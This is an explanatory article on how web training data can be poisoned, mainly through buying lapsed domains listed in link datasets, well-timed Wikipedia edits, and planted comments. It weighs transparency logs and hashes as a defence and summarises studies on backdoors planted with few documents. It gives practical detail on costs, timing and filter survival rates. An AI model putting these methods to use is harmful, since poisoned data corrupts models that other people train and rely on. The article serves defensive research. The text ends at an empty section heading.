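# Public tamper-evident logs for web training data: can they expose poisoning through repurchased domains?

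## How web pages become training data and how domains change hands

Developers train large language models on text that programs called crawlers have copied from billions of public web pages. Nobody vouches for most of those pages, and control of them can pass to strangers. When the holder of a domain, or web address, stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and publish something else there. A buyer who wants to influence future models can therefore get text or images into their training data without breaking into any system. One possible safeguard is a transparency log, a public list that the operator can only add to, built so that outsiders can detect any deletion or alteration. Browser makers already rely on such logs, under the name Certificate Transparency, to expose wrongly issued certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A log for training data would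 record what crawlers received from each page and when each domain changed owner.

### From web server to training corpus

A beekeeping page that a local club publishes on its own domain can enter training data through a crawl, an automated visit to many web pages that saves what each server returned. The largest free source of crawls is Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 whose archive now exceeds ten petabytes. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes (TiB) of uncompressed content. A tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes.

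Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself by name and obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a site crawlers should not visit. When CCBot requests the bee page, the club's server returns a stream of bytes containing technical headers followed by the page's code. The server could return different bytes tomorrow or to another visitor. CCBot cannot fetch everything, so Common Crawl ranks addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links. CCBot is more likely to visit the bee page if well-connected sites link to the club's site.

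The server's response goes into a WARC (Web ARChive) file, which keeps the headers and the code together. Common Crawl cuts off very large items, and the limit has been 5 MiB since March 2025. It derives two other kinds of file from the WARC files: WAT files, which hold metadata and links, and WET files, which hold the plain text of each page. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl in which the compressed WARC files take up 84.78 TiB and the WET files 5.84 TiB, so the text is about a fifteenth of the archive by size.

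Developers do not train on this text as it stands, because much of it is abusive, repetitive or left over from menus and error messages. The usual filters, according to Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), are of four types:

- Language filters keep one language, most often English.
- Keyword lists and simple rules drop pages or lines. One such rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark.
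- Classifiers score each page by its likeness to a reference collection that the developers consider good.
- Deduplication removes identical pages or passages, and sometimes near-identical ones.

Filters can judge the quality of a page indirectly. In 2020, the research group EleutherAI made Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, using a classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. The group set the threshold for similarity to those pages so that the filter kept the amount of text it needed. The bee page would get through if it was in English and its text was similar enough to those pages.

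None of the filters on Baack's list checks who controls the domain. They assess only the text, so clean, fluent prose published by a domain's buyer will probably pass. The filters also change the text, so the final training text differs from what the crawler saved. Anyone who designs a log has to decide which version to record.

Baack's 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. That data supplied more than 80% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for OpenAI's GPT-3. But the August 2026 crawl reached only 33.1 million registered domains, about one in twelve of those in existence. Baack also notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers. A log of Common Crawl's pages would leave out what those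 crawlers collect.

### Snapshot datasets and link-list datasets

A snapshot dataset contains the saved pages themselves. Common Crawl releases its data this way, as do the makers of most text corpora derived from it, such as C4, which Google filtered from a single crawl in 2019. A link-list dataset contains only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the content later. LAION-5B, a collection for training image models, lists five billion image addresses with accompanying text; the images would fill several hundred terabytes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the two kinds "centralized" and "distributed", and attribute the use of distributed datasets to storage costs, privacy concerns and copyright.

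The two kinds fix their content at different times. Let *t* be the time when the maintainer first collected an item, and *t′* the later time when a user obtains the dataset.

| | Snapshot dataset | Link-list dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at *t* | The content itself | The address and the caption |
| Fixed at *t′* | Nothing | The content, separately for each user |
| Effect of a change to the page after *t* | None on copies of that snapshot | Reaches everyone who downloads afterwards |

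The download time *t′* may be years after *t*, when the list was compiled. Two laboratories that download from the same list a year apart can end up with different images for the same captions without either noticing. Whoever gains control of an address in the meantime decides what later users receive. Carlini and colleagues named the attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning".

A snapshot closes that opening, but it also preserves whatever the server returned at *t*. If that was malicious, every copy of the snapshot contains it, even if the site's owner repaired the page an hour later. A page can also end up in both kinds of dataset. LAION-400M, a smaller forerunner of LAION-5B, took its pairs of images and text from Common Crawl, so the club's article could reach a language model through a snapshot while its photograph of a hive reached an image model through a link.

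### How a domain changes hands

Registering a domain is closer to leasing it than owning it, according to ICANN, the organisation that sets the rules for generic endings such as .com and .org. The club, as registrant, pays a registrar, a company that sells registrations. The registrar passes the technical details to the registry, which keeps the central directory for that ending. A registration runs for whole years, up to ten, and the registrant can renew it indefinitely but can never buy the name outright. ICANN compares a domain to a street address. The pages are stored separately on a server, and whoever holds the registration decides which server the address leads to.

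When a registrant stops paying for a domain, it passes through several stages before someone else can register it. The table shows the length of these stages, taken from ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) and Nominet's *Domain Lifecycle*, and their public status labels, taken from ICANN's *EPP Status Codes*. Nominet runs the .uk registry, but its guide also covers generic top-level domains.

| Stage | Length | What a visitor gets | Public status label |
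|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1 to 10 years, renewable | The registrant's site | ok, or various locks |
| Expired, in grace period | Up to 45 days | The old site at first, later an expiry notice or nothing | autoRenewPeriod |
| Redemption | 30 days | Nothing | redemptionPeriod |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | Nothing | pendingDelete |
| Released | Until someone registers it | Nothing | No record |
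| Re-registered | 1 to 10 years, renewable | The new registrant's site | addPeriod for the first days |

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to remind the old registrant about a month and about a week before expiry, and again within five days after expiry if the name has been neither renewed nor deleted. The registrar must also cut off the old site for at least the last eight days in which the registrant can renew. If it deletes the name less than eight days after expiry, it must cut off the site from the moment of expiry. During redemption, the registry disables the name, but the old registrant can still recover it, usually for a higher fee. After five more days of pending deletion, the first person to register the name gets it.

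Suppose the bee club disbands and its registration expires on 1 March. If the registrar waits the full 45 days, it cuts off the site by about 7 April and deletes the name on 15 April. The redemption period lasts until 15 May, and the name is released on 20 May, 80 days after expiry. A monthly crawler might save the club's page in March, an expiry notice or nothing in April, nothing in early May, and a new owner's page in June. A registrar may also delete a name as soon as it expires. The name is then released after 35 days, a period that could fall largely between two visits to the same page.

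Some changes of owner leave no gap. The club could sell its registration while the site is running. ICANN's rules also allow for registration agreements that let the registrar change the registrant's details after a name expires, so an expired name can pass to someone else without being deleted or released. The recovery policy covers only generic endings. It excludes country-code endings such as .de and .uk, which accounted for 148.6 million of the 401.6 million registered names at the end of June 2026, according to DNIB's *The Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026).

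Domain registrations routinely lapse. DNIB, a statistics service sponsored by the .com registry Verisign, put the renewal rate for .com and .net at 75.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so registrants gave up about one in four of the names due for renewal. The latest estimate was 31.0% for the newer generic endings, and 17.5% for .xyz alone. These rates are a poor guide to how many domains in a given training set have lapsed, because they cover every registered name, including many that never had a page worth crawling. But they do suggest that a log of owner changes would have many entries.

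### What stays behind when the owner leaves

When the club's domain lapses, other sites' links to it remain and lead to whatever the next owner puts there. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) studies the same problem in systems that use domain names as identifiers. It points out that these systems cannot subscribe to notices of ownership changes, so they have to check for themselves, and many check only once.

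The consequences of a domain changing hands depend on how often a system checks ownership. Maven Central, a public repository of Java software, verifies that a publisher controls a domain only when the publisher first claims the matching name. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that about 15% of those claims had outlasted the publisher's ownership of the domain. One version of the Ethereum Name Service, which ties domain names to cryptocurrency wallets, repeats the check at every use and had no such outdated claims. An entry in a link-list dataset resembles the Maven case but is arguably more exposed, since compiling the list involves no ownership check.

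Criminals have exploited leftover links like these for years. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on attacks through the outside resources that websites load, describes a campaign discovered in 2022. The attackers had re-registered the domain of an analytics service that closed in 2014 and used it to serve code that stole credit card details. More than 40 online shops were still loading files from that domain.

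A new owner may also inherit the old site's standing in search results, which rests partly on those surviving links. By March 2024, buying domains for this purpose was common enough for Google to write a rule against it. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines "expired domain abuse" as buying an expired name and repurposing it mainly to manipulate search rankings. The buyer of a well-connected domain probably also inherits some of its priority in Common Crawl's crawl, because that priority depends on harmonic centrality, which is calculated from links that outlast the sale.

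Most buyers of old domains want advertising income, search traffic or a good name, and have no interest in AI. A change of owner alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### Poisoning, backdoors and hashes

Data poisoning means placing content in training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Carlini and colleagues note that modern models tolerate a great deal of random noise, but a tiny amount of deliberately designed material can produce a specific fault. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens to use the trigger, which is a reason to monitor data as it is collected.

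The basic tool for watching it is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. Here are the first 16 of the 64 characters that SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces for two sentences that differ by one full stop:

```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog    d7a8fbb307d78094...
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.   ef537f25c895bfa7...
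```

Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and compare. If the hashes match, the files are for practical purposes certain to be identical. A transparency log can combine billions of such hashes into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top hash commits to every entry below it. A mismatch shows only that something changed, because a new date in the page footer or a resized photograph alters the hash just as a malicious rewrite does.

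For the bee club, a log of crawled content and changes of owner would contain one hash for the page in March, a different one in June, and a dated entry between them for the new registrant. Neither the changed page nor the new owner would be remarkable alone, but together they might justify checking the June text before anyone trained on it. Many pages would have no earlier entry to compare, because Common Crawl was visiting about 0.7 billion of the addresses in its August 2026 crawl for the first time.

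## Poisoning datasets that are lists of links

Suppose a stranger registers the bee club's lapsed domain and puts a different picture at the address of its hive photograph. Anyone who then downloads the images from a list of links that includes that address gets the stranger's picture with the club's caption, "a beekeeper inspecting a hive".

In hundreds of earlier papers, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter training data and studied the effects. In a 2023 paper on split-view poisoning, revised in 2024, Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get altered data into a training set, and how much it would cost. They studied ten image datasets. Seven pair images with captions, and the three oldest, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, pair photographs of faces with names.

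### What the attacker controls

The paper assumes a weak attacker, with little money or skill and no inside knowledge of the people who compile or download the dataset. The attacker knows which addresses are on the list because the maintainer has published it, but cannot add or remove addresses or edit the captions. The attacker controls only what a small number of the listed addresses return, and everyone else is assumed to behave honestly.

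The attack works whenever the attacker takes over the domain between collection, at *t*, and download, at *t′*. The picture was harmless at *t*, so the maintainer could not have caught the attack by inspecting it then. After the takeover, the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that matches domain names to servers, sends every request to the attacker's server. The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because keeping the domain registered is enough to control every later download from it.

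Carlini and colleagues compare the misunderstanding to confusing two kinds of pointer in the programming language C. Users treat the list as a pointer to data that cannot change, but only the pointer is fixed.

An attacker who wants to control as many images as possible looks for cheap domains that serve a lot of them. Since the captions are fixed, an attacker with a particular target searches the list for captions that mention it and buys the domains that host those images.

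An attacker needs to buy the domain that serves the image, which may not be the one where the caption appeared. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a case study of consent in image datasets, describes how curators extract image addresses and their accompanying text from archived pages without considering the address of the page itself. If the bee club's page displayed a photograph from an equipment supplier's server, an attacker would need the supplier's domain, not the club's. A log of owner changes would have to cover image hosts as well as the sites whose pages a crawler saves.

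The attack also depends on users not checking that the image they receive is the one the maintainer saw. Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the paper, therefore objected that the attack exposed only the lack of a standard protection, not a flaw in an established one. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked that protection, though the maintainers of six of the paper's ten datasets have since published hashes of their images. The objection is reasonable as a comment on novelty, but it made little difference to users of these datasets, who had no protection either way.

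Besides buying a lapsed domain, an attacker could change what an address returns by breaking into the website, putting pressure on its owner or altering unencrypted traffic on its way to the user. Carlini and colleagues did not measure these other methods, so their figures cover only part of the exposure. But a purchase is easier for a log to expose than the other methods, because it changes the registrant as well as the content.

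### What was for sale in 2022

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each dataset in May 2022 and again in August 2022, each time from two distant data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four DNS lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the reply that means a name does not exist.

The interval between the lookups helps exclude lapsed names that were not yet available to new buyers. Such names also vanish from the DNS during the 35 days of redemption and pending deletion, but a name missing in both months had probably been through that period. The test misses domains that already had a new owner, since those resolve normally. It therefore measures how much an attacker could still have acquired in 2022, but not how much new owners had already acquired.

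By this test, 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, were on expired domains. The share was 1.51% for COYO-700M, a list of about 700 million images, and 6.48% for PubFig. LAION-2B-en has more than two billion entries, so even 0.29% is about six million images.

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but the release date is an imperfect guide. COYO-700M was the newest of the ten, yet its share of expired domains was about five times that of LAION-2B-en. Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper when it came out on 30 August 2022, and they tested it the same day. They found that about a million of its images, or 0.15%, were on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $10,000 in total. COYO's makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so the earliest domains had time to expire before the list was released. Recording hashes only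 on release day would have been too late for those images, so a maintainer has to record each hash at the moment of collection.

An attacker can use an expired domain only if it is for sale. Carlini and colleagues called a domain buyable if it was expired and at least one registrar offered it in August 2022. They excluded domains held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from squatters is often slow and expensive. They took prices from Google Domains and checked only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset, ranked by images per dollar, so their results are minimums.

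"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is 40,000 images, at about 0.15 cents each. Earlier experiments on uncurated data often needed to poison no more than 0.01% of the data, and some worked with 0.001%.

The figures for larger budgets are less clear. The 2023 version of the paper gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, for $10,000. The text of the 2024 revision gives the same range for $1,000, but a tenth of the money should buy less, so it is safer to attach the range to $10,000. On that reading, $1,000 would have bought somewhere between the 0.01% available for $60 and the figures for $10,000.

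All these prices and percentages describe the domain market in 2022 and are based on standard registration fees alone. An attacker who wanted one particular domain might have had to bid against a squatter.

### Who was still downloading

Taking over a domain achieves little if nobody downloads the dataset any more. Some of the ten datasets were years old by 2022, and laboratories could have been reusing copies they already had. To find out whether the datasets were still being downloaded, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each, the three buyable ones with the most images and three chosen at random. In slides for a 2023 talk, they reported that these domains accounted for 0.01% of LAION-5B, LAION-400M, COYO-700M and several of the others. They also noted that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the previous six months had trusted the new owner not to poison it.

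The new owners answered every image request with a "404 Not Found" reply, which download tools treat like any other dead link, so users lost nothing they would not have lost anyway. The front page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

From August 2022, a server recorded the time of each request, the full address requested and a hash of the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It ran for six months and received about 15 million requests a month. Some came from ordinary crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. To separate these from real downloads, Carlini and colleagues assumed that each downloader used a single IP address and required it to pass two tests within the same period:

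- **Recall:** it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six.
- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to the purchased domains were for images in that dataset.

A crawler that explores whole sites will usually fail the precision test, and a visitor who fetches a few pictures will fail the recall test. The figures for CC3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, show how much each test removes:

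| Test applied | IP addresses | Image requests per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| Precision only | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| Recall only | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

Most of the excluded addresses failed the recall test. The 64 addresses that passed both tests were under 3% of the total but made more than half of the requests.

Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets in six months that they could have poisoned. Even the oldest datasets had at least three such downloads a month. The 2023 slides list minimum monthly downloads of 10 for LAION-400M, 29 for CC3M and 33 for Conceptual 12M.

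Two further observations suggest that these were dataset downloads. Most of the visitors that fetched Conceptual 12M requested its images in exactly the order of the published list. That order is random, so a visitor without the list would have had no reason to follow it. In addition, 77% of all traffic carried an identifying label written into the code of img2dataset, a popular tool for downloading image lists. The label imitates a version of Firefox that had been out of date since February 2020, so few of those requests can have come from people browsing.

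The true number of downloads was probably higher. Some users paused and resumed from a different IP address, which could make them fail the recall test. Many others downloaded only a selection. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, and someone downloading it would request too few images from the purchased domains to be counted. Control of a domain on one large list therefore also extends to smaller lists derived from it. The study could not determine how many of the 800 downloads led to a trained model.

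### What a thousand replaced images did

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on a model by poisoning only their own copy of LAION-400M. They used it to train an OpenCLIP model, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP. Such a model learns to place each image close to its caption in a shared numerical space, and it classifies a picture by finding the nearest label in that space. Earlier work had poisoned models of this type, but it used datasets of three million images and assumed the attacker could write the captions. LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger, and someone who buys a domain can't change the captions.

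One aim was to make the model mislabel a chosen picture. The researchers picked ten object classes, such as "apple". For each class, they found 1,000 captions that contained the class name and belonged to images on domains that could be bought. They replaced all 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture, so that training repeatedly paired that picture with the class name. The domains for all ten classes would have cost no more than $1,000 in total. After training, the model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten pictures.

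The other aim was to make a safety filter reject harmless pictures. The filter came with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and uses CLIP's numerical space to measure how close a picture is to a list of sexual or otherwise unsuitable concepts. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers replaced 1,000 images that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. The paper's main text reports a success rate above 90%, but its appendix gives 90%, which would be nine of the ten pictures.

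A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, or one in 400,000. Because training is expensive, the researchers ran all the attacks in a single training run, replacing about 20,000 images in total. That is 0.005% of the dataset, half the share that an attacker could control by spending $60 on domains. However, an attacker who needs particular captions cannot simply buy the cheapest domains.

These results are strong evidence that replaced images can change a model's behaviour, but the success rates are rough. Six successes in ten pictures are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. Each attack affected one picture that the attacker had chosen in advance. It did not make the model mislabel pictures in general as apples, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the fault.

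The experiment also left out any filtering between download and training. LAION's makers originally used CLIP to select pairs whose image and caption matched. A user who repeated that check after downloading would probably discard many crude replacements, because an unrelated picture would match the original caption poorly. Carlini and colleagues did not test this, or whether an attacker could design pictures that pass the check.

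Models of this type were still vulnerable to poisoning in 2025. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, 2025) reports success rates of up to 95.83% for poisoning and 98.68% for backdoors, even against three defences designed for CLIP. But that attack works through the text, which someone who buys an image's domain cannot alter, so the result is better evidence of weak defences during training than of the danger from lapsed domains.

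### Dead links in newer datasets

Developers have continued to publish and use lists of links since 2022, partly for legal reasons, and the lists now cover text as well as images. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 122 million texts from German academic websites but releases only the addresses and descriptive data. The paper points to uncertainty in European copyright law about redistributing such a collection, and cites LAION-5B as a precedent.

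No later study appears to have repeated the 2022 test for expired domains. Several have counted failed downloads, a much broader category that includes deleted files and sites that block automated visitors. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) is the closest comparison. It tried 371.8 million image links from the DataComp project and recorded the cause of each failure. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines a random sample of 12.8 million links from CommonPool, DataComp's largest collection.

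| Date of test | Dataset | What the researchers counted | Share of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | CommonPool sample | All failed downloads | 21.4% |
| April 2025 | CommonPool sample | Links on sites where every link failed | About 12% |
| April 2026 | DataComp | All failed downloads | 23.9% |
| April 2026 | DataComp | Name unknown to the DNS | 2.9% |
| August 2026 | RefinedGAW web pages | All failed downloads | 64% |

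The 2.9% figure is the most comparable to those from 2022. It is ten times the share for LAION-2B-en and nearly twice that for COYO-700M, but it comes from a looser test. The 2022 study required four failed lookups over three months, while the 2026 figure comes from a download tool's error messages, so it may include temporary faults and discontinued subdomains, such as a "photos" address under a domain that its owner still holds. No one checked how many of the domain names were for sale. Still, 2.9% of the links tried is 10.9 million images, nearly 300 times the 0.01% that earlier attacks needed. Even if most of those domains were unavailable, an attacker could still have plenty to buy.

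Links in CommonPool decayed quickly. Its makers had removed every image they could not download in March 2023, so all the failures arose within about two years. Sites where every link failed make up about 12% of the sample, which is roughly an upper limit for lapsed domains. The true share is probably much lower, because the most common of these sites was still running and displayed a login screen, and the most frequent error among the largest of them was a refusal of access.

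The failed downloads in RefinedGAW are less useful to an attacker. Idahl and colleagues found that users could still download only 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDF documents. Of the pages from June 2025, 75% were still available, compared with 19% of those from February 2013. DNS failures were among the main causes. But the crawler had stayed within about 150 domains belonging to German universities and similar institutions, which seldom give up their domains, so most of the missing names were probably subdomains that only the institution could restore. The share of dead links in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of its exposure to attackers who buy expired domains.

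Another weakness of failed downloads as a warning sign is that they stop when an attack begins. A link to a lapsed domain produces an error until someone buys the domain and serves a valid image. Common download practices can make this worse. *Theia* (2026) collected 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a list of links to pictures of disasters and accidents. Its download tool checked that each file was complete and replaced each dead link with another from the 1.7 million remaining. This is a sensible way to handle broken links, but it skips domains that nobody owns and accepts images from those with a new owner.

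Some datasets avoid the problem by including the images. *MONET* (2026) distributes the image files for its 103.8 million image–text pairs, but 46.3 million of those pairs come from LAION-2B-en and 18.5 million from COYO, which are older lists of links. If a domain changed hands after LAION listed it and before the image was obtained for MONET, the new owner's picture could have entered the collection.

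## Poisoning crawled text, and how few documents it takes

To poison a snapshot dataset, an attacker has to get the text onto a page before the crawler saves it, since buying the domain afterward does not change the saved copy. A hash check cannot detect this poisoning, because the maintainer computes the hash from the poisoned page. The text also has to pass the developers' filters, and enough of it has to remain to change a model.

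### Editing Wikipedia just before it is copied

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will rarely reach a training set. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers download periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, known as dumps. An attacker who knows when a dump will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand, and later repairs will not reach that dump. Carlini and colleagues named this attack "frontrunning poisoning".

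In 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, taking nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use the timing of one copy to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They combined those predictions with 18 months of records showing how quickly volunteers reverted edits. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the article is copied, or so early that someone reverts it before then. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles.

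The researchers made no edits, and nobody could have poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia in practice, because that would have required editing every article in a day without triggering Wikipedia's rate limits and bans. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. It is a cautious estimate because it uses the least favourable timing for the attacker within each range of uncertainty and allows only one attempt per article. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

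Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences:

- **Random order.** If the software copies articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker can't tell when an edit has to be in place. Vandalism on English Wikipedia lasted 2.5 hours on average, so a bad edit would be live for about a tenth of the copying period, and roughly 90% of articles would escape.
- **A one-day hold.** Wikimedia could copy an article, wait a day, apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and only then release it. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the dump.

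Neither defence works well for articles that few people watch, or against changes that look harmless to a human reader. An attacker with several accounts could also weaken the first defence by repeatedly restoring a reverted edit.

Wikimedia now marks the old dumps as deprecated and offers a new type of export. Its engineering ticket *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes moving dump production to a new data pipeline so that Wikimedia can switch off the old system. The 6.5% estimate therefore applies to a process that is being retired, and no one appears to have repeated the measurement on its replacement.

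A hold works for Wikipedia because people check the edits. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted reviewer, and that an ordinary web page can legitimately change drastically between two visits. The new owner of a lapsed domain doesn't need to time the change, because nobody else can revert the page and the text can stay up until the crawler arrives.

### Comments on other people's pages

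An attacker can also add text to a page they don't own by posting a comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training corpus. To avoid posting on real sites, they took pages that Common Crawl had saved in late 2025 and replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the altered pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, the open training corpus for the Olmo 3 language models.

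| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Graf and colleagues note that the overall rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%).

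In an experiment described below, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. If 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus, getting 250 documents in would take 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 attempts. But most of those attempts would be on pages without comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful posts.

Other parts of the estimate overstate what an attacker could do. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, but only about 23% of the comment pages in a separate count accepted posts without an account. Some sites also have defences against automated posting that do not show in a saved page. Because every page in the sample came from a crawl, the estimate does not account for the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the comment appears.

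Advertising on other people's sites does not get text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages and found no text advertisements. Scripts fill those slots after a page loads, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

### Why a page the attacker owns is different

These rates do not carry over to a repurchased domain, and most of the differences favour the attacker. An owner can write on every page of the site, so the 3.4% no longer applies. Text extraction should also be less of an obstacle, because the tools are designed to keep a page's main text, which the owner controls, and discard the rest.

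The filters are the least certain part. They accept or reject a whole page, so a comment's chances depend largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not far above the 5.5% for pages with inserted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite failed comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Changing a comment does little to help a page that is in the wrong language or poorly written. A domain's owner can avoid both problems, so 5.5% is probably too low for an owned site. However, a crawler may save only some of the site's pages, deduplication may remove pages that are too alike, and some filters block particular addresses.

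No one seems to have measured how much text from repurchased domains gets past training-data filters. Some people already publish text meant to spoil training data, and they disagree about whether it works. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 151 data-poisoning actions, most involving tools that generate text or code. In the online threads it examined, 11 claimed that the output gets past the filters and 16 expected the filters to remove it.

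### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues also tested whether comments of this kind affect a model. They mixed short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, into text from Dolma 3. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on this mixture. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

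An unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time, close to chance. That rose to 63.7% with 0.001% poison and 71.5% with 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers, the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This removed most of the effect from the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% poison, the gap between poisoned and clean models shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

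The passages contained no trigger, so this was a general bias and not a backdoor. The test is also weaker than the survival estimate might suggest, because the researchers added the passages directly to the training data and repeated the same 40 for each pair of companies. Deduplication might have removed many of the repeats.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several types of poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The plain claims that one company was better survived in 65.3% of documents, while random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2%. For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore seems to defend well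 against backdoors with odd-looking triggers but poorly against falsehoods in ordinary prose.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until 2025, researchers usually described poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from web text. For a large model, 0.1% is a lot of text, which suggested that large models would be harder to attack.

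Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed as the training data grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination.

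The researchers planted a simple backdoor, borrowed from the 2024 paper, meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one token in 600,000. The effect was about as strong in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

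Souly and colleagues tested how long a different backdoor lasts, one that makes the model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its training from a partway point. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Brief fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, which taught the model to reply in English even to German questions, almost eliminated it. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who did not know what the backdoor did might not choose them.

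The 250-document result therefore applies to a crude backdoor measured straight after pretraining. The 2024 paper found that the gibberish backdoor could survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, but that was with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Neither result shows that 250 documents would affect a finished product.

### Backdoors that survive into agents

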